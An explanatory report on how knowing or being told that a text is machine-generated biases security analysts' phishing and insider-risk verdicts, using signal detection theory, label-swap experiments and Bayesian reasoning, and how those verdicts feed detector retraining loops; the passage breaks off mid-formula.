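# How knowing that a text is machine-generated biases security analysts, and what their verdicts do to retrained models

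## Why analysts review synthetic text and where their verdicts go

Security analysts spend much of their day deciding whether a text points to an attack. The text may be an email asking for a payment, a report on a criminal group, or a chat message from an employee who might be about to copy confidential files. Language models now write a good part of this text. Attackers generate some of it, and defenders generate some to test their filters and train new ones. Knowing or suspecting that a machine wrote a message can change an analyst's judgement of it. Security teams and their suppliers train the next version of the filter on these judgements, so each one can affect how later messages are filtered.

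Researchers have run few direct experiments on security analysts. Much of the evidence on how people treat machine-written text comes from readers of news, fiction and research abstracts, and some of the evidence on the effects of tiredness and experience comes from doctors reading medical images. These findings may or may not apply to security work.

### The security operations centre

A security operations centre is the part of an organisation that monitors its computers, networks and accounts around the clock and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for attackers that the alerts missed. Software raises far more alerts than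 the staff can study. In one large centre, about one in ten thousand daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

Many alerts concern network traffic or login records, but this report covers those that require an analyst to read prose, such as emails, threat reports and insider-risk messages. Threat reports describe an attacker's methods and infrastructure, and the analyst must decide whether they are credible and relevant to the organisation. Insider-risk messages are employees' chat messages, tickets and outgoing emails that may reveal theft, sabotage or carelessness.

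### Why some of the text is synthetic

Attackers use language models because they produce good text at low cost. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that models had written at least 51% of the spam in their collection by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money, the figure was about 14%. Nobody can tell for certain from an email who wrote it, so these figures are uncertain, and the shares may well have changed since. Akamai, which sells security services, describes attackers in its *State of the Internet Report* using AI to vary their phishing templates and to write in many languages at once.

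Attackers can also use models to tailor messages to their targets. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this with 7,700 participants. Emails that a model had personalised from web searches drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, whether people or models had written the generic ones.

Defenders, by contrast, generate text because they cannot get enough real examples. Companies rarely release internal email because doing so would compromise privacy and reveal how they operate. The best-known public collection of real company email, from the bankrupt energy firm Enron, contains no phishing. Data on insider threats are even harder to obtain. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) note that the data are confidential and the threats few. They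 therefore had a model generate log entries, which are hardly prose, and made 1% of them threats.

The dataset in *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) is closer to what an insider-risk analyst reads. It simulates 51 days at a company. A program fixes the facts, and language models write the chat messages, tickets and emails. A disgruntled employee writes passive-aggressive chat messages, while a malicious one keeps his deliberately neutral, which makes him harder to spot. Flynt built the dataset to test language models, but a human reviewer could work through the same material.

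### One email through the pipeline

In an invented example, Dana, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing firm, receives an email that appears to come from a freight company the firm uses. It thanks her for last month's payment and asks her to send future payments to a new bank account, starting Friday. The email has no spelling mistakes, links or attachments. An attacker produced it with a language model, which in this role is called the *generator*.

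The firm's *detector*, a model that classifies messages as threats or benign, scores the email 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm quarantines anything above 0.80, so the email lands in Dana's inbox. She finds the new account odd and presses the report button. If she had paid instead, no analyst would have seen the email, at least not that week.

What happens to a reported email depends on the product. Microsoft has published enough about its own to follow Dana's message through. Gurucharan (2021), in *Reporting an email in Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, sets out the order of events:

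1. The system removes simulated phishing, meaning the harmless test messages that firms send to their own staff.
2. It runs the current filters again, in case they have learned something since delivery, and opens any links and attachments in an isolated environment.
3. Other models compare the message with similar reports from other customers.
4. Human graders take the submissions that rank highest on signs such as severity and unusual volume. They examine headers, links, attachments and the sender's reputation, and assign a verdict that can override the automated one.

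That account is five years old, but Microsoft's *Use the Submissions page to submit suspected spam, phish, URLs* still lists review by human graders among the checks (except for US government customers, whose data is not allowed to leave the organisation). More recently, an AI agent has begun reviewing reported emails first, inside the customer's own centre. According to Microsoft, the agent resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. If it mistakes an attack for a false alarm, a human reviewer may therefore never see the attack.

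Suppose Dana's email does reach an analyst, who records a judgement called the *verdict*. Microsoft offers three verdicts on the page where a firm's administrators review reported email: phishing, spam, and no threats found. The analyst sees fluent writing, a supplier the firm knows and nothing to open, and wrongly chooses "no threats found".

In the process that Gurucharan describes, the system applies the analyst's verdict to the reported message and to every message in related clusters. A "good" verdict moves messages from quarantine back to inboxes, and a "phish" verdict moves them from inboxes to quarantine. New mail with the same pattern automatically gets the same classification. Microsoft also adds the labels to the data it uses to retrain its filters. One analyst's mistake about one email can therefore enter the training set many times, and the next detector may score the next bank-account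 letter at 0.25 where the old one gave 0.41. The new scores then influence which messages reach analysts, whose verdicts train the detector after that. This cycle is a *retraining loop*, and later sections discuss how repeating it affects a detector. A generator can be part of a similar loop if reviewers choose which of its texts to keep for further training.

When an administrator marks a message and notifies the employee, that verdict does not change the filters. If reports go only to the firm's own mailbox, someone must also submit the message to Microsoft before it can affect the filters. An analyst who corrects the AI agent can have the correction stored as a written lesson, which the agent consults for similar emails without being retrained. So whether a mistaken verdict does lasting damage depends partly on settings the analyst may never have seen.

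Teams are also under pressure to retrain quickly. Akamai puts the average life of a phishing attack at 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, down from 48.3 days two quarters earlier. A team that waits months to double-check its labels will be training on campaigns that have already ended.

### Where the analyst learns who wrote it

The *origin* of a text is its author, which may be a person, a language model, or both. An *origin label* is what the reviewer is told about the origin, whether true or false. The reviewer may get this label from a folder name such as "llm_phish_v3", or from a team leader who mentions at the start of a shift that this week's batch includes generated messages. A banner or column on the screen may also show it. Microsoft, for example, provides a "Phish simulation" column so that administrators can track reported test messages separately.

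Dana's email carries no such label, because attackers don't supply one. The analyst may still guess the origin from the style, and a guess can influence judgment much as a label does, with the added problem that nobody records it. *Blind review* removes the labels so that the analyst is not told the origin, but it cannot stop the analyst from guessing.

If two groups of analysts read the same email, labeled "AI-generated" for one group and "written by a person" for the other, any difference between their verdicts beyond chance is the *label effect*. Most experiments on it come from outside security.

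### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A reviewer can correctly judge whether a machine wrote a text, whether it is realistic, or whether it is a threat, and still get the other two questions wrong.

Dana's email is machine-written, realistic and a threat. If her personnel department uses a language model to tidy up a reminder about holiday forms, the result is machine-written, realistic and harmless. A scammer who types his own clumsy appeal for a money transfer has produced a human-written threat that few people would find convincing. The "Phish simulation" column adds to the confusion because it doesn't directly show whether a message is machine-written, realistic or a threat. It marks the message as a test, which a person could have written by hand, and a busy reviewer will reasonably take that to mean no attacker sent it.

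No attacker sent the phishing messages in a generated training set, so none of them literally threatens anyone. The reviewer has to judge whether each message would be a threat if it arrived in the ordinary way. An analyst who knows the text is synthetic may instead label it "benign" because no attacker sent it, or mark it down because it reads like an exercise. Either answer might be sensible on its own terms, but both make bad training labels because the detector will have to classify real versions of these messages.

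Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, separated the question of whether an email is phishing from the question of whether it is machine-generated. They used ChatGPT to write emails for a fictitious company, usually in matched pairs, so that a legitimate and a phishing message might both concern a payroll change. Team members then checked the emails for plausibility and clarity, and in a last round dropped 23 of 169. Of the remaining 146, 69 were phishing and 77 legitimate. Because all the emails were generated with ChatGPT, their origin cannot help anyone identify the phishing.

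### Measuring a reviewer

Scoring verdicts requires knowing the right answers, which a synthetic set includes. Flynt, for example, writes the true labels to a separate file that the system under test never reads. In live work, the analyst's verdict is often the only answer available, so teams that want to measure their reviewers must mix in *gold items*, whose answers someone has established independently.

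The *miss rate* is the share of real threats that the reviewer judges to be benign, and the *hit rate*, H, is one minus the miss rate. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of benign texts that the reviewer judges to be threats.

Neither rate means much alone. An analyst who calls everything a threat never misses one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, therefore separates two things that jointly produce the rates. It assumes that each text arouses some amount of suspicion, that threats arouse more on average, and that the amounts for threats and for benign texts follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer says "threat" whenever suspicion passes a certain cutoff. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint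 between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell threats from benign texts at all. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before saying "threat", and a negative c means the reviewer needs only a little.

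In a study by Winokur and colleagues, thirty members of the public completed a short training module, then correctly identified 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. With H = 0.747 and F = 0.112, z(H) is about 0.67 and z(F) about −1.22, which gives d′ ≈ 1.88 and c ≈ 0.28. The participants could tell the two kinds of email apart fairly well, and they leaned towards calling an email legitimate.

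If their sensitivity stays the same but the criterion moves to −0.28, the hit rate rises to 88.8%, which looks like better detection, but the false-alarm rate also rises to 25.3%. They say "phishing" more readily without being any better at telling it from ordinary mail. An "AI-generated" label could shift the criterion in this way, or it could make people read less closely and lower d′. If a study reports only the share of threats caught, readers can't tell which of these happened.

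When threats are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If reviewers kept their original rates on 10,000 emails of which 1% were phishing, the share that Gelman and colleagues chose for their logs, they would catch about 75 of the 100 phishing emails and flag about 1,109 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. About 94% of their "threat" verdicts would then be wrong, and the next detector would learn from those verdicts. The true figures would differ, partly because people tend to miss more threats when threats are rare. An analyst who reads a hundred such emails will also see only about one threat, which is too few to estimate a hit rate.

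### Random error and bias

Two analysts will sometimes disagree about the same email, and an analyst may change her own verdict a week later. When the errors behind these disagreements are random, adding reviewers helps. If each of three analysts independently has a 25.3% chance of missing a given phishing email, a majority vote misses it about 16% of the time.

Bias is error in the same direction each time, and adding reviewers does not remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that a "synthetic" banner raises each analyst's chance of missing that email to 60%. A majority vote of three analysts would then miss it about 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single analyst. The analysts will also mostly agree, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

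A bank that would rather investigate a hundred harmless emails than lose one large payment has good reason to set a low criterion, so a nonzero criterion is not in itself a bias in this sense. The criterion is biased when it moves with something that has no bearing on whether the text is a threat, such as a folder name or the hour of the shift. Agreement between reviewers who all saw the same folder name will not reveal this bias. A team can find it by checking verdicts against gold items, or by showing the same text to different analysts under different labels.

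## How an origin label changes a reader's judgement

A reader who gives a low mark to a text labelled "AI-generated" may be reacting to the label or to the quality of the text. Most researchers who have tried to separate these two causes recruited members of the public to judge summaries, stories, news articles and answers to everyday questions, and none of these participants had to spot a threat.

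### The same texts under three conditions

Showing people correctly labelled machine-written and human-written texts and comparing the marks doesn't isolate the label's effect, because the writing differs too. If the machine's texts score lower, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the label and how much from the writing. Equal scores don't show that readers are impartial either, because readers may find the machine's texts better but mark them down by the same amount for their origin.

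A better design randomly assigns readers to three groups and gives each group the same pairs of texts. The blind group is told nothing about origin, the second group sees the true labels, and the third sees swapped labels, with the machine's text marked "human-written" and the person's text marked "AI-generated". Because the groups differ only in what they are told about origin, comparing their judgements reveals the label effect.

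Suppose that each reader picks the better text of a pair. Call the share who pick the machine's text B in the blind group, T with true labels and S with swapped labels. If labels move that share by the same amount e in either direction, then

T = B − e

S = B + e

and S − T = 2e. The quality of the texts has dropped out. The average of T and S should also come back to roughly B, which is a handy check on whether labels do work equally in both directions.

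Swapping the labels in a pair changes both at once, so a bonus for the text marked "human" looks the same as a penalty for the text marked "AI". To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to present one text at a time and show some readers no label.

### Choosing between two labelled texts

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran all three conditions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers compared a human-written text with one written by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. Depending on the task, they chose the more readable Wikipedia introduction, the clearer and more relevant summary of a news article, or the paragraph that argued its case better. Each task had 600 pairs, and three workers judged every pair in every condition, for a total of 16,200 judgements.

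Without labels, workers chose the machine's text slightly more than half the time. They chose it less than 40% of the time in all three tasks when the labels were correct, and 68% to 77% of the time when the labels were swapped.

The paper's headline figure, a preference of "over 30%" for text labelled human, is easy to misread. It is a relative rise. In the readability task, the human text's share went from 48.8% blind to 64.8% with true labels, which is 16 percentage points, or about a third of 48.8. (For the persuasion task the paper's text gives a rise of 26.1%, though its own table implies about 30%.)

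Before choosing a text in the blind condition, workers had to guess which one a person had written, so they were thinking about origin even without a label. Their preferences were related to their guesses. The guesses were wrong about half the time for readability and persuasion and 43% of the time for summaries, so their effect should largely cancel out in the averages. Still, the blind condition doesn't show how readers behave when the question of origin has never come up.

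Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did not mention AI to their blind group. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial story about a man on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of these styles, they had GPT-4 write its own version from a plain telling of the story and a one-line instruction. Then 556 people compared Queneau's passage (in English translation) with GPT-4's and chose the better match for the style. Each person judged five styles in one labelling condition. Thirteen language models did the same task, and in a follow-up fourteen models judged passages that all fourteen had written.

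The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine's text.

| Judges and task | Blind (B) | True labels (T) | Swapped labels (S) | Shift (S − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, readability (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Workers, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Workers, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |
| 556 people, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
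| 13 models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models judging 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

In every row the average of T and S is within three points of B, so labels seem to shift choices about equally in both directions. The 556 people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions until they learned which ones those were. With true labels, their choices were statistically no different from chance (47.8%), so a researcher with only that figure might have wrongly concluded that readers treat the two kinds of writing alike.

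On the same measure, the shift among the Mechanical Turk workers was more than twice as large as the shift among the readers of Queneau. The tasks and the people differed, so we can only guess why. Hurried workers may have used the plain labels to choose between two nearly equal paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers with approval rates just above 80% and discarded only answers given in under 20 seconds.

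The literary experiment has its own weakness, because its labels named specific writers. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Some of the 13.7 points may therefore reflect respect for a published author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human", and found shifts of similar size. But they ran these repeats only on models, so we don't know whether people's judgements would shift as much without the names.

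All thirteen models favoured the "human" label more strongly than the people did, which weakens the case for using models in place of human judges. In the follow-up, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under true and swapped labels. In 32.5% of the pairs, the model changed its choice, and it usually reversed its reasons too. Under true labels, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the Cockney passage from Queneau's book as authentic, but with the labels swapped, one called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". When a model brought up rule-following under both sets of labels, it used the argument to support the other side 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may be justifications rather than the cause of the choice.

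One of the thirty styles, a lipogram without the letter e, had a rule that anyone could check, and GPT-4's attempt broke it nine times. Models chose this faulty text in 28.9% of runs under its true label and in 63.9% under a "human" label. People showed the opposite pattern, with 12 of 31 choosing it under its true label and 6 of 33 under the "human" label. This is weak evidence that a checkable rule protects people from the label's influence, because the difference could be chance with so few readers, and people also showed a small reversal on the science fiction passage, which has no such rule.

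### Judging one text at a time

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see two versions of a text side by side. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which each question came with one answer, from either a person or a model. The questions came from sites such as Stack Overflow and ranged from politics to programming, according to *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary from HSE, the researchers' university. Half the participants learned whether a person or a model had written the answers. Participants generally preferred the model's answers, but the preference was significantly weaker among those who knew the origin.

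That result may have arisen because readers thought less of the machine's answers once they knew the source, or because they thought more of the human ones. Zhang and Gosline studied this using marketing copy from professionals, from a model, and from two kinds of collaboration between them. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023), readers who didn't know the source rated the copy highest when the model had written it alone or determined the final version. The gap narrowed when readers knew the source, which the researchers attributed mainly to favouritism towards people and much less to dislike of AI.

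The study had another group that would be worth including in future studies. According to MIT Sloan, these readers knew that the copy came from four different methods but not which method had produced each text. An analyst is in much the same position when a team leader mentions that this week's batch includes generated messages.

When researchers label a single news article or policy message, the effects are small and sometimes absent. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income on a page styled like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a line naming ChatGPT as the author. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in the policy by a similar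 proportion, but had no significant effect on support for the policy or on worry about misinformation.

Half of the sample had first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. The researchers expected this to strengthen the reaction to the label, but it weakened the reaction. Based on their figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. When they ran the survey in mid-2024, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the drop may have come from unease about something unfamiliar.

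In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages with an "AI" label, a "human" label or no label. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on that shift, on willingness to share or even on judgements of accuracy. Disbelief can't explain the result, because 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. The study might still have missed an effect as small as the one in the British survey.

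Findings on false content conflict. Li and Yang tested labels on misinformation in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (2024). Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues report in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) that an "AI-generated" label in that study had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility, whether it was attached to machine-written misinformation or to human writing. They contrast this with a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which participants trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although people had written every profile.

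The Debrief, a news site, reports an odder result from an experiment with more than 400 people who read social media posts about science. An AI label raised the credibility of misinformation and lowered that of correct information. If this result holds up, it is worse than a general loss of trust, because the label would make readers less able to tell true posts from false ones. In signal detection theory, that is a fall in sensitivity (d′), not a shift of the criterion. A researcher who averaged over true and false posts could miss the effect entirely.

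In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to rate research abstracts that were written by a person, written by a model, or edited by a model from a person's draft. Readers who knew the origin gave higher average ratings than those who had to guess it, for all three kinds of abstract and on all five scales (trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness).

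The rise in trust when readers knew an abstract's origin is less surprising when broken down by type of abstract. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human abstracts was 0.38 when readers had to guess the origin and 0.78 when they knew it. For edited abstracts it rose from 0.28 to 0.83, and for fully machine-written ones it barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54. Readers therefore trusted machine-written abstracts slightly more than human ones when guessing but less when they knew the origin, which is the familiar pattern. The rise itself is uncertain, because there were 69 participants and the published tests compare each average with the neutral point of the scale, not one group with the other.

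The guessing may have created part of the difference. Akpinar and colleagues describe the uninformed readers as "detectives" who searched the prose for signs of a machine, while informed readers judged the research. Guesses about the kind of abstract were correct in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give with three options. Joos and colleagues, by contrast, didn't mention AI until their 214 participants had finished rating LinkedIn-style posts. Those participants trusted AI-altered posts as much as the originals, and later identified which were which 49% of the time.

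"Blind" readers may therefore never think about origin, or they may be trying to guess it, and the label's effect may differ between these two baselines. An analyst who sees no label is probably closer to the guessing reader, because she knows that attackers use language models.

### Telling readers before or after they judge

All of these comparisons involve separate groups of readers. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had the same people judge a text twice. Their 261 Japanese participants read texts such as an apology letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel, and rated the supposed author's trustworthiness, competence and other qualities. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the corresponding sentences,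 and had them rate the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with light human correction, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random.

Ratings fell on all five measures as the stated share of AI rose. For letters to friends and other social writing, ratings of trust, caring and likability fell most. Readers who knew more about AI lowered their ratings less.

Asking each reader twice can reveal a small effect with a small sample, because comparing readers with themselves removes the variation between generous and strict readers. With separate groups, that variation remains as noise, which is one reason Wang and colleagues needed thousands of people to measure a change of 4%.

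On the other hand, a participant who answers the same 27 questions twice, with only a sentence about AI in between, can hardly miss what the experiment is about. She may change her answers because she thinks she is expected to, or keep them to look consistent. Readers who saw "0%" also answered twice, so repetition alone can't explain why ratings fell further at higher percentages. But "90%" is also a stronger hint than "10%" about the expected answer, so participants' guesses about the experiment could still explain some of the difference.

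Readers who learn late that a text is machine-generated also learn that someone concealed its origin. Long (2025), in *Disclosure Dilemma*, tested this with health messages and found that a source lost more credibility when readers learned afterwards that AI had written its message than when the source said so at the start. An experiment that compares judgements before and after disclosure may therefore measure resentment at the concealment as well as the effect of the label.

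The more informative design depends on when the analyst sees the label. An analyst who opens a folder called "llm_phish_v3" knows the origin before she starts reading, so separate groups are the right model for her. If she has already recorded a verdict when a colleague mentions that the email was generated, the way she reconsiders it is closer to what Nakano and colleagues measured.

### Why the label might have an effect

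Swapping the labels shows how large the effect is but not what causes it. Readers would favour whichever text is labelled "human" if they presumed that machine text took no effort, distrusted its facts, looked harder for its faults or wanted to please the experimenter.

What people think "AI-generated" means supports the idea about effort. Altay and Gilardi (2024, cited by Wang and colleagues) found that people were sceptical of headlines with that label, even when the headlines were true or human-made, because they assumed that a machine had done all the work. Among the 929 comments that Nakano and colleagues analysed, 103 complained of laziness or a lack of personal effort, and 77 of those came from readers who had seen an AI share of 50% or more. Another 183 comments called the use of AI appropriate or merely helpful, mostly at lower shares. An experimenter can test the idea by keeping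 the text fixed and varying the AI's stated role, for example by comparing "written by AI" with "written by a person, spelling corrected by AI". That test alone won't show that effort is the reason, since readers may also assume that a person who wrote the text checked the facts.

Wang and colleagues favour distrust of accuracy as the explanation. They connect it with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's output when a person's is available, but say their experiment can't rule out other mechanisms. Distrust of accuracy alone doesn't easily explain the Mechanical Turk results, where the label changed judgements of readability as much as judgements of persuasive force. Whether a paragraph about a town reads smoothly has little to do with whether its facts are right. A cleaner test would ask about style and facts separately, and include facts that readers can look up. If the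 label still lowers the marks for style, or for facts that readers have just confirmed, distrust of accuracy can't be the whole cause.

Readers may mark labelled text down because they look for faults in it. After the disclosure, 132 of the comments to Nakano and colleagues described the writing as mechanical, unnatural or cold. Those readers had already read the same sentences once, and the highlighted ones differed from the rest only by chance. They may have imagined the faults or noticed real ones they had missed the first time. Reading times in the Queneau experiment suggest that readers did not search carefully, since they took about 116 seconds without labels and about 90 with them, as if the label saved them some work. Planting errors in the texts would help test this explanation. Readers who search harder should find more of the errors in texts labelled "AI", while readers who merely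 dislike the label should lower the mark without finding more errors.

Participants may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted and answered accordingly. The purpose is easy to guess when two texts appear side by side, one marked "human" and the other "AI", and studies with this design found the largest shifts. The British survey put one line at the end of one article and found a small effect. This pattern is consistent with guessing, but it could also arise because a forced choice between two nearly equal texts turns a slight preference into a clear win for one of them. To reduce guessing, experimenters can show each reader only one label, disguise the study's purpose, ask at the end what participants thought it was about, and pay for correct answers where they exist.

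### From lay readers to analysts

The most useful result for someone who reviews phishing emails is that a label can change how people judge identical words, and that without a label they mostly can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote them. Technical knowledge may not help people much to tell the difference. Over 80% of the readers in the experiment on abstracts held or were working towards a doctorate, and all of them had used language models.

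The 13.7-point shift in literary preference doesn't show how many attacks an analyst would miss. An analyst's verdict on whether one message is a threat can be right or wrong, but the table records preferences between two paragraphs, which have no right answer. Nobody can calculate a miss rate, a sensitivity or a criterion from those choices.

We don't know which way an "AI" label would bias an analyst's verdict. Lay readers who react to the label usually think less of the text. An analyst who thinks less of a payment request might call it a threat because it seems suspicious, or benign because it reads like an exercise. We can't use experiments on news and fiction to predict which verdict the analyst will reach.

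Repeated exposure could also change the label's effect. The Mechanical Turk workers judged at most three pairs in each condition, Queneau's readers judged five, and the British sample read a single article. An analyst may see the same banner hundreds of times a week and either stop noticing it or come to rely on it. She also knows far more about language models than the British public did in 2024, so she may penalise labelled text less if unfamiliarity caused part of the British readers' penalty.

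The analyst also has better evidence than those readers had. She can check headers, links and a sender's history, much as a reader can check a lipogram for the forbidden letter. But Dana's email about the new bank account had no link or attachment. If a generated copy of it appeared in a training batch with its origin in the folder name, the analyst would have little to judge by except the wording and the label.

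## When origin is evidence of a threat and when it is not

An analyst may be right to let a text's origin influence her verdict. If attackers use language models more than ordinary correspondents do, a machine-written email is somewhat more likely to be an attack than a human-written one. The same reasoning fails in a folder of generated training emails, because a model wrote the harmless ones too.

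### Origin as evidence in live mail

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a firm's incoming emails are threats, and that language models wrote 60% of the threats and 20% of the benign emails. Out of 10,000 emails, the numbers are:

| | Machine-written | Written by a person | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Benign | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Share that are threats | 5.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

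Before the analyst knows anything about an email, the chance that it is a threat is 2%. Once she learns that a machine wrote it, only the first column matters, and the chance rises to 120 out of 2,080. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(threat | machine-written) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.058

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. It multiplies the odds, so odds of 1 to 49 become 3 to 49.

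Knowing that an email is machine-written nearly triples the chance that it is a threat, yet 94% of the machine-written emails are still harmless. An analyst who called every machine-written email a threat and every other email benign would catch 60% of threats and wrongly flag 20% of harmless emails, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. Winokur and colleagues tested members of the public, who reached about 1.9 by reading a different set of emails.

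The ratio also depends on how much ordinary email models write. If they came to write 60% of benign email too, knowing an email's origin would not help the analyst identify threats. For some kinds of attack, machine origin may already be evidence that an email is benign. Hao and colleagues estimate that models write only about 14% of business email compromise, the kind of fraud in Dana's inbox. If models write 20% of ordinary email, the ratio for this fraud is 0.7, and learning that a machine wrote an email should make the analyst slightly less worried that it is this kind of fraud.

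All of this assumes that the analyst knows the text's origin. If she only has a hunch, and her hunches are no more accurate than those of the lay readers who mostly performed at chance, the hunch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should disregard it.

She can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she finds an email suspiciously smooth, raises her estimate because attackers use models, and then sees a banner confirming that a model wrote it. If she raises her estimate again by the same factor, she arrives at 15.5% where the evidence supports 5.8%. The same can happen if the detector has already used the email's style in its score.

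### When every text is synthetic

When a model wrote the entire test set, 100% of the threats and 100% of the benign texts are machine-written. The likelihood ratio is 1, so knowing the origin should not change an analyst's estimate that a text is a threat. If 2% of the set are threats, a text known only to be machine-written still has a 2% chance of being one.

The analyst may also know how many attacks the designers included in the set, which does matter. Nearly half of the emails that Winokur and colleagues kept were phishing, so a reviewer who knew this could reasonably expect far more threats than in her own inbox. A team leader who announces "this batch is synthetic" may convey both that a machine wrote the text and that the batch contains many attacks. The analyst's verdicts may then change because she expects more attacks, which has little to do with who wrote the text.

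Datasets cause more trouble when their benign and malicious emails come from different sources. A team short of phishing examples might take its benign emails from the Enron collection and have a model generate the attacks. Origin then reveals every label, so an analyst who notices the difference in style can score 100% without asking whether a payment request makes sense, and a detector trained on the set can learn the same shortcut.

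That possibility affects how to read results such as those in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (Eze and Shamir, 2024). Their machine-learning tools could distinguish AI-generated phishing from both regular email and human-written scams with high accuracy, and the generated emails differed in style from the human scams. If people wrote the regular emails, a tool could do well by recognising machine style alone. It might then flag a legitimate email that a model had edited, such as a personnel department's reminder about holiday forms. Checking this would require a test that includes legitimate emails written by a model.

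### "Only a test" and "a machine wrote it"

An analyst who knows that a text is synthetic can make two opposite errors.

The analyst may discount a generated email as only a test. In the live queue this can be correct, since a phishing simulation from her own firm is harmless. In a training set, it produces a wrong label. She might also assume that whoever built the set made the attacks obvious, so a generated copy of Dana's email, with no link or attachment, must be harmless. Either thought raises her criterion. If she instead skims the batch because she thinks nothing depends on it, her sensitivity will fall.

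An analyst may treat machine style as a sign of malice. She may suspect a reminder about holiday forms because it is fluent, generic and a little too polite, and she has heard that attackers write like this now. In live mail, that style might be weak evidence of an attack, but she gives it too much weight. When every message in a set is synthetic, the style can't help her separate malicious messages from harmless ones, and if she relied on it consistently she would flag them all.

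Discounting shows up as missed threats, and suspicion of machine style as false alarms.

### A stricter threshold is not worse discrimination

Suppose an analyst catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 20% of benign texts when she doesn't know their origin. When texts of the same difficulty are labeled "synthetic", she catches 65% of threats and wrongly flags 10% of benign texts. These rates are invented too. The last row of the table shows a different analyst, whose hit rate falls by the same amount but whose false alarm rate rises.

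| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Label, stricter threshold | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Label, worse discrimination | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 |

A manager who looked only at hits couldn't tell the two analysts apart, although they need different remedies. A reminder about how to treat synthetic texts might undo one analyst's stricter threshold, but it would do less for the other, whose discrimination has got worse.

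Overall accuracy can mislead even more. On 10,000 emails with 200 threats, the stricter threshold results in 30 more missed attacks and 980 fewer false alarms. The share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to 89.5%, but the firm is worse off if one missed attack does more harm than about 33 false alarms.

Signal detection theory also gives a figure for how far a label *should* move the threshold. The criterion that keeps the expected cost of mistakes lowest is

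c = ln(k) / d′

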